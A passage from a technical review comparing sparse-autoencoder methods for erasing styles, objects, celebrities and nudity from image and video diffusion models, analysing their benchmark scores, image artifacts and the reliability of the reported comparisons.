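An SAE user may want to remove a concept that nobody labelled when the SAE was trained. To test SAEParate on such concepts, Kim and colleagues trained it on 25 of the 50 styles and then removed both seen and unseen styles. They found the latents for each unseen style after training, using pictures of that style, as SAeUron always does. In this test, IRA measures whether the image model can still generate other styles, and CRA measures whether it can still generate objects.

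| Styles tested | Method | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | SAeUron | 99.76 | 99.23 | 98.48 |
| Seen in training | SAEParate | 97.00 | 98.35 | 96.40 |
| Unseen | SAeUron | 51.00 | 67.38 | 98.36 |
| Unseen | SAEParate | 72.60 | 68.49 | 98.40 |
| All 50 | SAeUron | 75.00 | 90.18 | 80.74 |
| All 50 | SAEParate | 84.80 | 83.42 | 97.40 |

On unseen styles, SAEParate's UA is 21.6 points higher than SAeUron's. Training with labels for some styles apparently makes it easier to find a latent that represents a new one. Retention is nearly the same for both methods. After one unseen style is removed, the classifier fails to recognise other unseen styles in almost a third of the pictures. The contrastive loss had no labels for these styles, so it could not separate them, and they seem to share latents about as much as in a plain SAE.

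Across all 50 styles, however, SAEParate's IRA is almost seven points lower than SAeUron's and its CRA is almost 17 points higher. Kim and colleagues take the higher CRA as evidence of less damage to other concepts, but the two methods' totals may not be comparable. Each of SAEParate's totals is exactly the average of its scores for seen and unseen styles. SAeUron's total CRA of 80.74% is more than 17 points below its CRA for either group, and its total IRA is seven points above the average for the two groups.

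A total can legitimately differ from that average because removing a seen style may affect unseen ones, and the separate scores for seen and unseen styles leave out such cases. SAEParate's totals seem to leave them out too. If SAeUron's totals were also simple averages, its IRA would be 83.31% and its CRA 98.42%, and SAEParate would be about equal in IRA and one point lower in CRA. The separate scores are the safer basis for comparison.

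### Five objects in turn

Removing several concepts means suppressing several sets of latents at once, so small amounts of damage can add up. Zhang and colleagues removed six styles in turn with eight methods that don't use SAEs and found two common problems. First, retention could collapse after a single new request. UCE's retention fell from 81.42% to 29.38% with the second style. Second, styles that a method had already removed could return. ESD's UA on its first target dropped from 100% to 75% by the time it had removed all six.

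Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on objects, removing architectures, bears, birds, butterflies and cats in that order. Retention is the average of IRA and CRA.

| Objects removed | SAeUron, retention | SAEParate, retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.91 | 97.11 |
| 2 | 93.27 | 93.94 |
| 3 | 87.32 | 92.51 |
| 4 | 18.40 | 88.83 |
| 5 | 4.96 | 87.67 |

SAeUron's retention collapses when butterflies are added to the list of concepts to remove. After the fifth removal, its UA is above 97% for every target, but this means little because the classifiers can hardly recognise anything in the pictures.

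SAEParate avoids the collapse but removes some of the targets less completely. After five removals, its UA is 98.04% for architectures and between 86% and 90% for bears and birds, but only 73.33% for cats and 66.67% for butterflies. UA for earlier targets also falls and rises as more targets are added. For architectures, it goes from 96.08% to 70.59% when bears are added, back up to 92.16% with birds, down to 68.63% with butterflies and up to 98.04% with cats. A change in the classifier's guesses could cause part of this. If removing an object leaves nothing identifiable in a picture, a slight shift may be enough to turn the label "Architectures" on or off.

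The difference in retention may come from the size of the interventions as much as from latent sharing. For these five objects, *SAEmnesia* lists SAeUron multipliers from −10 to −30, while SAEParate's are between −0.1 and −0.25. Five large interventions can move an activation far outside its normal range even if no two targets share a latent. Better separated latents would still explain part of the difference if they are the reason the small multipliers are sufficient.

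SAeUron's score of 4.96% after five objects is not typical of the method, because its collapse also depends on the targets or the set-up. The nine-object test in *SAEmnesia* used a different list, and SAeUron's retention was still 48.4% at the end.

### What the labels had to specify

SAEParate improves removal even for styles it had no labels for, but it improves retention by a large margin only where the training labels separated the target from its neighbours. The largest retention gain comes after five successive removals, where SAeUron's retention collapses, and the gains for dog breeds and style–object pairs are also large. When only one object was removed, SAeUron already retained about 95% of other concepts on average, so SAEParate had little room to improve.

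The tests differ in how much the user must decide before training. The object SAE needs labels for all 20 objects, but the user can choose which ones to remove later, so the five successive removals required no new training. The SAE for pairs needs the list of 50 targets in advance, because the loss uses only those pairs as anchors. The dog-breed labels distinguish only the target from everything else, so the user must choose the target before training.

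The gains in retention for pairs and dog breeds thus come from SAEs built for particular removals. With SAeUron, a user can add a new target after training by collecting labelled pictures and computing new importance scores. The same is possible with SAEParate, but the test on unseen styles suggests that it would then protect the new target's neighbours no better than SAeUron does. To protect them better, the user would have to retrain the SAE, which took about 69 hours on one graphics card for the pairs.

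## Whether separate latents make removal cleaner and harder to undo

A latent can detect a concept reliably and still be a poor tool for removing it. Cassano and colleagues tested four SAEs for this problem: SAeUron's, SAEmnesia's, a G-SAE they adapted to Stable Diffusion, and an existing SAE for SDXL Turbo, a newer image generator. Suppressing latents often damaged the picture with all four, including SAEmnesia and G-SAE, which tie each concept to one latent.

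### Activations outside the normal range

The SAE's ReLU never outputs a negative activation, so the decoder never receives one during training. A negative suppression multiplier makes the activation negative, so the generator's later layers receive a vector unlike those they normally process.

Suppose a patch vector has length 100, and a selected latent contributes 10 at right angles to the rest. If the latent's average activation on the target is 2 and the multiplier is −20, SAeUron's suppression rule multiplies the activation of 10 by both numbers, giving −400. The vector is now about 412 long and points mostly away from the concept.

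To measure how often this happens, Cassano and colleagues generated one picture of each object and recorded the vectors of the patches where the SAE detected it, with and without suppression. The first column below gives the share of individual numbers in the vectors that fall outside their original distribution, and the second gives the share of vectors whose length falls outside its original distribution. Both use each method's median multiplier. The last column gives the artifact rate, which is the share of pictures in which a vision-language model found visible faults after removal.

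| SAE | Values outside range | Lengths outside range | Artifact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 51.3 | 57.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7 | 100 | 61.0 |

Without removal, the artifact rate is 2% for Stable Diffusion and 1% for SDXL Turbo. The original vectors have lengths of around 100, while some suppressed vectors reach 1,000.

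The first two columns can differ widely because a vector with many large values can be too long even when each value is within the normal range. This is clearest for G-SAE, which moves each detected patch a fixed distance against the reserved latent's decoder direction. If the adapted version rescales that direction to the length of the activation, as the original method does, a multiplier of −2 moves a patch by twice its own length. When the activation and the decoder direction are at right angles, the edited activation is 2.2 times as long as before, which would explain why almost every length is out of range.

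G-SAE still has the lowest artifact rate of the four, so unusual length alone doesn't predict damage. The share of unusual values fits the artifact rates better, but four systems are too few to establish a relationship. Changing the multiplier within one system gives better evidence. In the horse pictures, for example, stronger multipliers caused severe faults.

### What one latent per concept changes

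SAEmnesia leaves visible faults in 49.8% of its pictures, compared with 57% for SAeUron. It also removes more of the target, so the improvement doesn't come from weaker removal. But if the damage came mainly from splitting concepts across latents, SAEmnesia should have avoided most of it.

This may be because SAEmnesia's smaller multipliers don't keep the patches any closer to normal, since the share of unusual values is almost the same for the two methods. Having one latent per concept makes it easier to choose what to suppress, but it doesn't limit how far suppression moves a patch.

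The seven-point difference is also uncertain. The automatic judge missed more than half of the damage that people saw in a sample of SAEmnesia's pictures, and Cassano and colleagues report no human check of SAeUron's. They also list the low SAeUron scores from *SAEmnesia* instead of those Cywiński and Deja published. If the artifact rate comes from the same set-up as the low scores, SAeUron might do less damage in Cywiński and Deja's set-up.

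Leaving out the reconstruction error may also cause some of the damage with SAeUron and SAEmnesia, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cassano and colleagues change the original activation directly with G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE, so no reconstruction error is lost, yet the artifact rates are still 43.1% and 61%.

### Replacing patches instead

Cassano and colleagues propose using the latents only to find the concept. Their method, patch embedding replacement (PER), overwrites the patches that contain the concept with other patches from the same feature map.

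At each denoising step, the method marks a patch if any selected latent is more active there than its average over the labelled data. This is the threshold that SAeUron uses to decide when to suppress a latent. Let $M_p$ be 1 for a marked patch and 0 for any other. The new vector at position $p$ is

$$x'_p = \begin{cases} x_q & \text{if } M_p = 1, \text{ with } q \text{ drawn at random from the patches where } M_q = 0 \\ x_p & \text{if } M_p = 0 \end{cases}$$

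The method therefore passes on only vectors that the generator has just produced, though perhaps for another part of the picture. It does not use the SAE's decoder and has no multiplier to tune. If every patch is marked, which is rare, it uses random noise instead.

A cat also affects the vectors just outside its outline, so the method can pad the marked area by $p$ patches in each direction. If a cat fills an 8 × 8 block of the 16 × 16 grid, the method replaces 64 patches without padding. If diagonal neighbours count, it replaces 100 patches with a padding of 1 and 144 with a padding of 2, which is more than half of the picture.

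The table compares suppression with replacement at a padding of 1.

| SAE | Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Artifact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Suppression | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | Suppression | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | Suppression | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 43.1 |
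| G-SAE | Replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Suppression | 13.92 | 85.55 | – | 61.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Replacement | 14.41 | 86.06 | – | 8.0 |

Replacement lowers the artifact rate far more than SAEmnesia's labelled training does. Switching from suppression to replacement with SAeUron's unlabelled SAE lowers the rate by about 41 points, while switching to SAEmnesia and still using suppression lowers it by seven.

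Replacement also raises CRA by 12.4 points for SAeUron and 9.5 for SAEmnesia, probably because the copied patches already have the right style. Pictures of retained concepts improve too: FID falls from 50.56 to 34.88 for SAeUron and from 40.82 to 33.35 for SAEmnesia. UA drops slightly for both SAEs.

G-SAE gains the most in removal. Its UA rises by 16 points with almost no change in retention, which brings its average over the three benchmark scores to 95.33%. This is the highest average in the comparison, 3.8 points above SAEmnesia with suppression. It is only 0.2 points above SAEParate's published average, which was obtained with suppression in a different set-up.

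On SDXL Turbo, replacement makes the pictures much cleaner but removes hardly any more of the targets. Suppression pushed 83.7% of the values out of range but reached a UA of only 13.92%. A large change to the activations can therefore ruin a picture without removing the object.

### How well the latents find the object

Without padding, replacement depends only on which patches the latents mark, not on the size of a multiplier, so it is a useful test of the latents themselves.

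| SAE, no padding | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 49.12 | 95.57 | 97.95 |
| SAEmnesia | 77.84 | 95.73 | 99.28 |
| G-SAE | 93.33 | 95.39 | 96.95 |

UA differs greatly between the three methods, but IRA is almost the same. SAeUron's latents miss enough of the object that the classifier still recognises it half the time, while G-SAE's latents hardly need padding. Labelled training therefore seems to help the latents cover more of the target without marking more of other objects. This is the benefit one would expect from less feature splitting, and it is much larger here than in the artifact rates under suppression.

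G-SAE's result could also be explained by its training labels, which describe whole pictures. Its latents may therefore mark some of the background around an object, which would have the same effect as padding. Cassano and colleagues show sample masks for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, which tighten around the object as denoising proceeds, but none for G-SAE. G-SAE also has the highest artifact rate of the three after replacement, which would fit masks that cover too much.

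Raising the padding to 2 increases SAEmnesia's UA to 93.92% but lowers its IRA to 85.16% and G-SAE's IRA to 84.61%.

Cassano and colleagues also tried replacing marked patches with the nearest unmarked patch instead of a random one, and SAEmnesia's UA fell from 77.84% to 59.51%. A likely reason is that the nearest patch often still contains traces of the object. They write that random patches do better on every score, but in their results, retention is slightly better with the nearest patch.

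### What replacement leaves unsolved

In the human check of image quality, reviewers found damage in 10% of the pictures made with SAEmnesia's latents and replacement, compared with 90.7% for suppression. In a second study, 26 people compared the two methods on 47 pairs of pictures. In 1,183 judgments, they preferred replacement 885 times and suppression 42 times. They called both pictures good 25 times and both bad 231 times, about a fifth of the total. Cassano and colleagues emphasise that replacement won 95.5% of the judgments with a clear preference, but this figure leaves out the ties.

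The improvement also varies between objects. With SAeUron's latents, the artifact rate falls from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, and from 88.2% to 27.5% for cats. It barely changes for dogs, from 56.9% to 52.9%, and stays at 31.4% for humans. These percentages are consistent with 51 pictures per object, so the change for dogs is two pictures.

Cassano and colleagues attribute similar variation in SAEmnesia's results to how well the latents detect each object. If the latents mark too little of a dog, pieces of it may remain between the copied patches. If they mark almost every patch, few clean ones are left to copy, and the picture may just repeat them.

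Shared latents also cause problems for replacement. If a latent is active on the heads of both cats and dogs, using it to find cats will also overwrite the heads of dogs. SAeUron's IRA under replacement is only 81.14%, the lowest of the three Stable Diffusion SAEs. Separate latents are therefore still useful, because they keep the method from marking the wrong object.

Replacing a patch discards everything in it, while suppression changes it along only a few decoder directions. If a person is holding the cat, replacement may erase the hands too. The benchmark hardly tests this, because each UnlearnCanvas prompt names one object and such overlaps are rare. Styles would be harder to remove this way, since a style usually covers the whole picture and leaves few patches to copy from. Cassano and colleagues test replacement on objects and nudity, but not on styles.

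A standard quality score can miss extensive damage to images. When SAEmnesia suppressed its top latent for nudity, the automatic judge found artifacts in 98% of the pictures, but the FID of 14.72 did not reflect this. Replacement lowered the artifact rate to 39.7% and the number of exposed body parts from 47 to 27. With SAeUron's latents, replacement slightly increased the number of exposed body parts, from 18 to 21.

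### Detection and steering in language models

Research on language models had already found that good detectors can be poor at steering a model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts at each of four places in the models.

For detection, they scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they tried to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

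| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, latent chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples makes detection much better and steering slightly worse. This mismatch between detection and steering also occurs outside SAEs, since the linear probe is one of the best detectors but steers worse than either version of the SAE. Wu and colleagues introduce ReFT-r1, which also uses a single direction but trains it for detection and steering together. It detects about as well as the probe and steers more than five times as well.

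The added losses in the labelled SAEs SAEmnesia, G-SAE and SAEParate train latents to detect concepts by controlling when they activate. None of these losses measures what an image generator draws after a latent is suppressed. ReFT-r1's results suggest that training on the effect of the intervention could help, though *AxBench* measures how well a method adds a concept to text, and removing one from a picture may work differently.

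Cassano and colleagues summarise two other papers on the side effects and limits of steering. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues changed latents to control when a model refuses a request. The model became safer but did worse on unrelated benchmarks, whichever latents they changed. Mayne and colleagues (2024) found that useful steering directions often need negative amounts of some latents, which an SAE's encoder can't produce.

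A later reply to *AxBench* is more favourable to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents that are active on most posts with a tag and on few others, which in practice selects against both feature splitting and latent sharing. They also filtered the latents by their measured effect on the model's output. On the *AxBench* test, the selected latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting.

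When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the filter for effects on the output, performance dropped only modestly. Latents they selected purely as detectors could therefore steer well, which suggests that detection and steering are less separate than *AxBench* implies.

Jørgensen and Hansen's test is easier than concept removal in one respect, however, because they steered with only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, whereas somebody removing a concept has to work with whatever latents the SAE has for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

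### The missing measurement for SAEParate

Kim and colleagues report no artifact rate for SAEParate, so it's unknown whether its better separated latents produce cleaner pictures. Their FID comparison doesn't show this either, because SAEmnesia has a better FID than SAEParate (56.15 against 63.98) despite its high artifact rate.

SAEParate may cause fewer faults because it adds the reconstruction error back and mostly uses small multipliers for single objects. In the earlier example of a patch with length 100, a multiplier of −0.1 would change the latent's activation from 10 to −2 and barely change the vector's length. But SAEParate's selected latents may have much higher average activations, which would make the change larger. In the same example, the strongest multiplier for style–object pairs, −11, would change the activation to −220 and make the vector about 2.4 times as long.

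Kim and colleagues regard patch replacement as a solution to a separate problem, since it changes the intervention while SAEParate changes the latents. The two methods could be combined by using SAEParate's latents to identify the patches to replace. Kim and colleagues don't test this combination, though doing so would show whether better separation still helps once the artifacts from suppression are gone.

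### Resistance to adversarial prompts

In separately run tests, adversarial prompts written to bring back a removed object lowered UA to 34.2% for SAeUron, 57.5% for SAEmnesia and 49.7% for SAEParate. All three had started above 83%, so labelled training makes a removal harder to undo, but the removal is still far from permanent. Replacement gives cleaner pictures than suppression, but Cassano and colleagues found that it left UA slightly lower after the attack for both SAEs they tested. The generator's weights stay the same, so it can still produce the object whenever a prompt gets past the intervention.

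## Tests on newer image and video generators

Nearly all the evidence on labelled SAEs comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which use a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the FLUX series use a transformer instead.

### Patches and words in one stream

In a U-Net, the image patches receive information from the prompt through cross-attention, and the prompt's vectors stay the same from layer to layer. A multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) treats both patches and words as tokens. In each block, every token receives information from all the others through joint attention, and the block then updates all the tokens.

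Kim and colleagues warn that a removed concept may return through the text tokens. If an SAE removes the cat from the image tokens after block 8, the text tokens still encode "cat", and the image tokens attend to them again in block 9. A U-Net has a similar weakness, since its later cross-attention layers use the same prompt, but SAeUron could at least be applied to blocks that mostly control objects or styles.

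SAEParate also loses the cross-attention map that it uses to weight patches during training. Joint attention contains a substitute. With $I$ for image tokens and $T$ for text tokens, its matrix of weights has four parts:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{II} & A_{IT} \\ A_{TI} & A_{TT} \end{pmatrix}$$

Kim and colleagues suggest using $A_{IT}$, the attention from image patches to words, but it isn't an exact replacement for cross-attention weights. In cross-attention, each patch's weights over the words add up to 1, whereas in joint attention the words share that total with the image patches. A patch showing part of a cat that attends mostly to the rest of the cat would put little weight on the word "cat" and so have little influence on training.

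### SAEParate on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Kim and colleagues tried a simplified version of SAEParate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, an MM-DiT with 24 blocks. They put the SAE on the image tokens of block 8, after checking how well a probe could separate the 20 objects at each depth. The objects were about equally separable in the early and middle blocks and harder to separate after about block 14.

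SAEParate raised unlearning accuracy from 43.3% with a plain SAE to 71.7%, but retention of other objects fell from 70.8% to 60.3%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it had improved removal with almost no loss of retention.

The cluster rate rose only from 0.435 to 0.498, whereas on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it had reached 1.00. After training with labels, about half of the samples were still closer to the centroid of another object, so contrastive training fell well short of its objective. Kim and colleagues don't say whether the simplified version kept the attention weights. If it didn't, that could partly explain the small rise, since leaving them out on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had lowered UA by 16 points.

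### SAEmnesia on SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but still uses a U-Net, so tests on it don't address the problem with text tokens. *SAEmnesia* compares its method on SDXL Turbo with the plain SAE that left many visible faults in Cassano and colleagues' tests. UA rises from 13.92% with the plain SAE to 63.63% with the new method, but retention, the share of pictures of other objects that the classifier still recognizes, falls from 85.55% to 45.15%.

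### What unfamiliar pictures do to the scores

Both tests use the UnlearnCanvas classifiers, which were trained on UnlearnCanvas images. Neither generator was fine-tuned on those images, so the generators' pictures look different and the classifiers make more mistakes. A mistake on a target object counts as a successful removal, and a mistake on any other object counts as damage.

It is possible to correct for part of this. Let $r$ be the share of target pictures from which the object really disappears, $s$ the share of other pictures in which the object is destroyed, and $m$ the share of intact objects that the classifier misreads. If the classifier never finds an object that has gone, then

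$$\text{UA} = r + (1 - r)\,m, \qquad 1 - \text{IRA} = s + (1 - s)\,m,$$

and the difference between them is

$$\text{UA} - (1 - \text{IRA}) = (r - s)(1 - m).$$

A poor classifier can shrink this gap but can't create one. The gap is zero for an unmodified generator and for a method that destroys every picture. Some objects are harder to recognise than others, but these differences cancel out if each object is the target in turn.

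| Generator | Method | UA | Retention of other objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Plain SAE | 43.3 | 70.8 | 14.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SAEParate | 71.7 | 60.3 | 32.0 |
| SDXL Turbo | Plain SAE | 13.92 | 85.55 | −0.5 |
| SDXL Turbo | SAEmnesia | 63.63 | 45.15 | 8.8 |

Labelled training widens the gap on both generators, so some of its benefit seems to carry over. But the gaps are small compared with those on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which are 91 points for SAEParate and 86 for SAEmnesia when calculated from the published scores.

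The plain SAE's result on SDXL Turbo is what we would expect if suppression did not selectively remove anything and the classifier mislabeled about 14% of all pictures. *SAEmnesia* lists a UA of 0% and a retention of 100% for the unmodified generator, but these look like assumed values, since a classifier would mislabel some unfamiliar pictures.

Most of the 40-point drop in retention must come from what SAEmnesia does to the pictures, because the same classifiers recognised 85.55% of the other objects in SDXL Turbo's pictures when the plain SAE was in use. *SAEmnesia* instead attributes the drop to a mismatch between the classifiers and the new pictures. Retraining the classifiers on each generator's own images, which the paper proposes as future work, would show how large the true effects are.

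### CASL: choosing latents by their effect on the picture

SAEmnesia and SAEParate both use labels to control when latents activate. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use them to learn which latents change a picture in the desired way. They train a plain SAE with an L1 penalty and freeze it. For each concept $c$, such as smiling, they then train a linear map from the latent activations $z$ to a change in the generator's activation:

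$$\Delta h = W^{(c)} z + b^{(c)}$$

The training loss uses CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, to push the edited picture from "face" towards "smiling face". A second term keeps the edited picture close to the original. The latents with the largest weights in $W^{(c)}$ are the ones that CASL ties to smiling. With a single latent $i$ and an editing strength $\alpha$, the edit is

$$\Delta h_c = \alpha\, z_i\, w_i^{(c)},$$

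where $w_i^{(c)}$ is column $i$ of $W^{(c)}$.

The direction of the edit therefore comes from the learned map, not the SAE's decoder. Two concepts could use the same latent and still edit the image in different directions, so a precise edit does not prove that the latent is specific to one concept.

*CASL*, by He and colleagues, tests a new method on old, small U-Net models that produce only faces, churches or dogs and take no text prompt. The experiments add attributes to pictures instead of removing concepts, so the results are only indirect evidence about removal.

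Their measure, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), divides the average change in a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change in its scores for the other attributes. A ratio of 1 means the target score changed only as much as the others did on average. They edited 32 faces for each attribute, using one latent, and compared CASL with five editing methods.

| Attribute | CASL | Best other method |
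|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Beards | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 |

CASL has the highest ratio for all five attributes, but its lead is large only for smiling. Its leads on the other four are at most 0.13, much smaller than the spreads of 0.6 to 1.2 that He and colleagues report around its scores for those attributes.

Even CASL's lead on smiling depends on the classifier. He and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other classifiers, and an editing method called SwiftEdit beat CASL on smiling with all three. With one classifier, images that had been reconstructed but not edited scored higher on "big nose" than the output of any editing method. He and colleagues advise using the ratio only to compare methods under a single classifier, but the ranking changes with the classifier, so such a comparison doesn't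 show which method is more precise.

The selected latents show feature splitting. A classifier given only the top latent for smiling was 67.1% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and one given the top 16 was 99.3% accurate. But using more latents made edits less precise.

He and colleagues measured side effects on other attributes but didn't count how many latents the concepts share, so their results wouldn't show whether smiling and youth had the same top latent.

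### EraseSAE: reserved latents for video

In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) remove concepts from two text-to-video transformers, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. Their SAE encodes each frame with convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches, whereas the SAEs described so far encode each patch separately. Each latent produces a map of activations over the frame.

The SAE has a context branch, which represents the scene, and a concept branch, which represents the targets and reserves a separate group of latents for each one. To train them, Wang and colleagues use the generator's attention between the image and the concept's words to mark where the target appears. The context branch has to reconstruct everything outside the marked region and output nothing inside it, so the concept branch must supply the target.

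A leakage penalty keeps the reserved latents to their own concept. If $f$ holds the concept branch's activations, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}} = \lambda_{\text{leak}}\, \frac{\lVert P \odot f \rVert_1}{\sum P},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $P$ is 0 for a concept's own latents inside its marked region and 1 everywhere else. A latent reserved for cats would therefore incur a penalty for activating on a dog or on the sofa behind the cat. SAEmnesia's assignment loss penalises neither.

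In the two-animal example, this training would favour the merged dictionary. The context branch must not activate on either animal, and neither animal's latents may activate on the other, so each group needs its own copy of the animal part $a$.

After training, Wang and colleagues select latents with a score that avoids the main weakness of SAeUron's. They compare a latent's average activation on the target, $\mu_c$, with its highest average on the background or any other listed concept, $\mu_{\text{base}}$:

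$$\text{score} = \mu_c \times \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\mu_c}{\mu_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

The full formula adds a small constant to both averages and drops latents that activate on too few pictures of the target. An animal latent that is equally active on cats and dogs scores zero, even if the list contains many unrelated concepts. Like Tian and colleagues' retain set, this method protects only the listed concepts.

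### Overlap between celebrities

Wang and colleagues measured overlap on five celebrities: Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift. For each selected latent, they calculated the share of its activity that falls on its own celebrity. The average share, which they call purity, was 0.76, compared with 0.37 for a linear SAE. A latent equally active on all five would have a purity of 0.20.

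So about a quarter of the activity still falls on the wrong person. The measure is also close to what the leakage penalty trains for, so it mostly confirms that the training worked. These five people look less alike than many pairs of celebrities do, which makes the test easier than telling cats from dogs.

The removal test is more independent. Removal reduced the share of videos in which an automatic celebrity detector recognised the target from 63.4% to 8.0% for CogVideoX and from 67.1% to 19.2% for HunyuanVideo. When one celebrity was the target, the detector still recognised the other four in 58.6% and 61.5% of their videos, respectively, about five points below the original rates. A negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid, preserved the others about equally well, but the detector still recognised the target in more than 40% of videos.

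### Locating the target without suppressing latents

EraseSAE uses its latents only to locate the target, as patch replacement does. At each denoising step it builds a mask $M$ from the selected latents and the context branch. The generator then estimates the noise twice, once with the original prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$) and once with a safe alternative ($\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$), and EraseSAE combines the estimates:

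$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{pos}} - s\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}}) \odot M$$

The original estimate stays unchanged outside the mask. Inside the mask, a strength $s$ of 1 gives exactly the estimate for the safe prompt, and a larger $s$ moves the estimate further from the target.

In tests on nudity, Wang and colleagues compared this guidance with two ways of editing activations, and compared their SAE with simpler SAEs. The table gives the nudity rate in HunyuanVideo's output and the output's structural similarity (SSIM) to the unaltered videos, where a higher SSIM is better.

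| SAE | Intervention | Nudity rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68.13 | – |
| Linear | Masked guidance | 12.76 | 56.97 |
| Convolutional, one branch | Masked guidance | 9.06 | 61.37 |
| EraseSAE | Masked guidance | 7.13 | 65.69 |
| EraseSAE | Subtracting the latents | 51.30 | 62.31 |
| EraseSAE | Zeroing the masked area across layers | 6.56 | 53.51 |

Subtracting the selected latents leaves most of the nudity in place, even with an SAE built to keep the concept separate. Zeroing the whole masked area across layers removes the nudity. This would be expected if later blocks restored a concept removed from only one block, though Wang and colleagues don't test that explanation. Guidance avoids the problem within each step because it acts on the generator's final estimate, after the last block.

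The choice of intervention also matters much more here than the choice of SAE. If the linear SAE used the same kind of guidance, as the comparison implies, it achieved about 90% of the reduction in nudity. But a test with a single target can't show whether the reserved latents protect neighbouring concepts, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the SAEs on the celebrities.

On CogVideoX, EraseSAE lowered the nudity rate from 28.25% to 2.62%. T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the generator, lowered it almost as much, to 2.88%, but its SSIM was 42.39, compared with 74.99 for EraseSAE. Wang and colleagues also tested the image generator Flux.1 dev on the I2P prompts. Detections of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 160, slightly fewer than the 173 left by UCE. The removal was uneven, as it had been for Tian and colleagues. Detections in the male category fell only from 38 to 27, while UCE left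 12.
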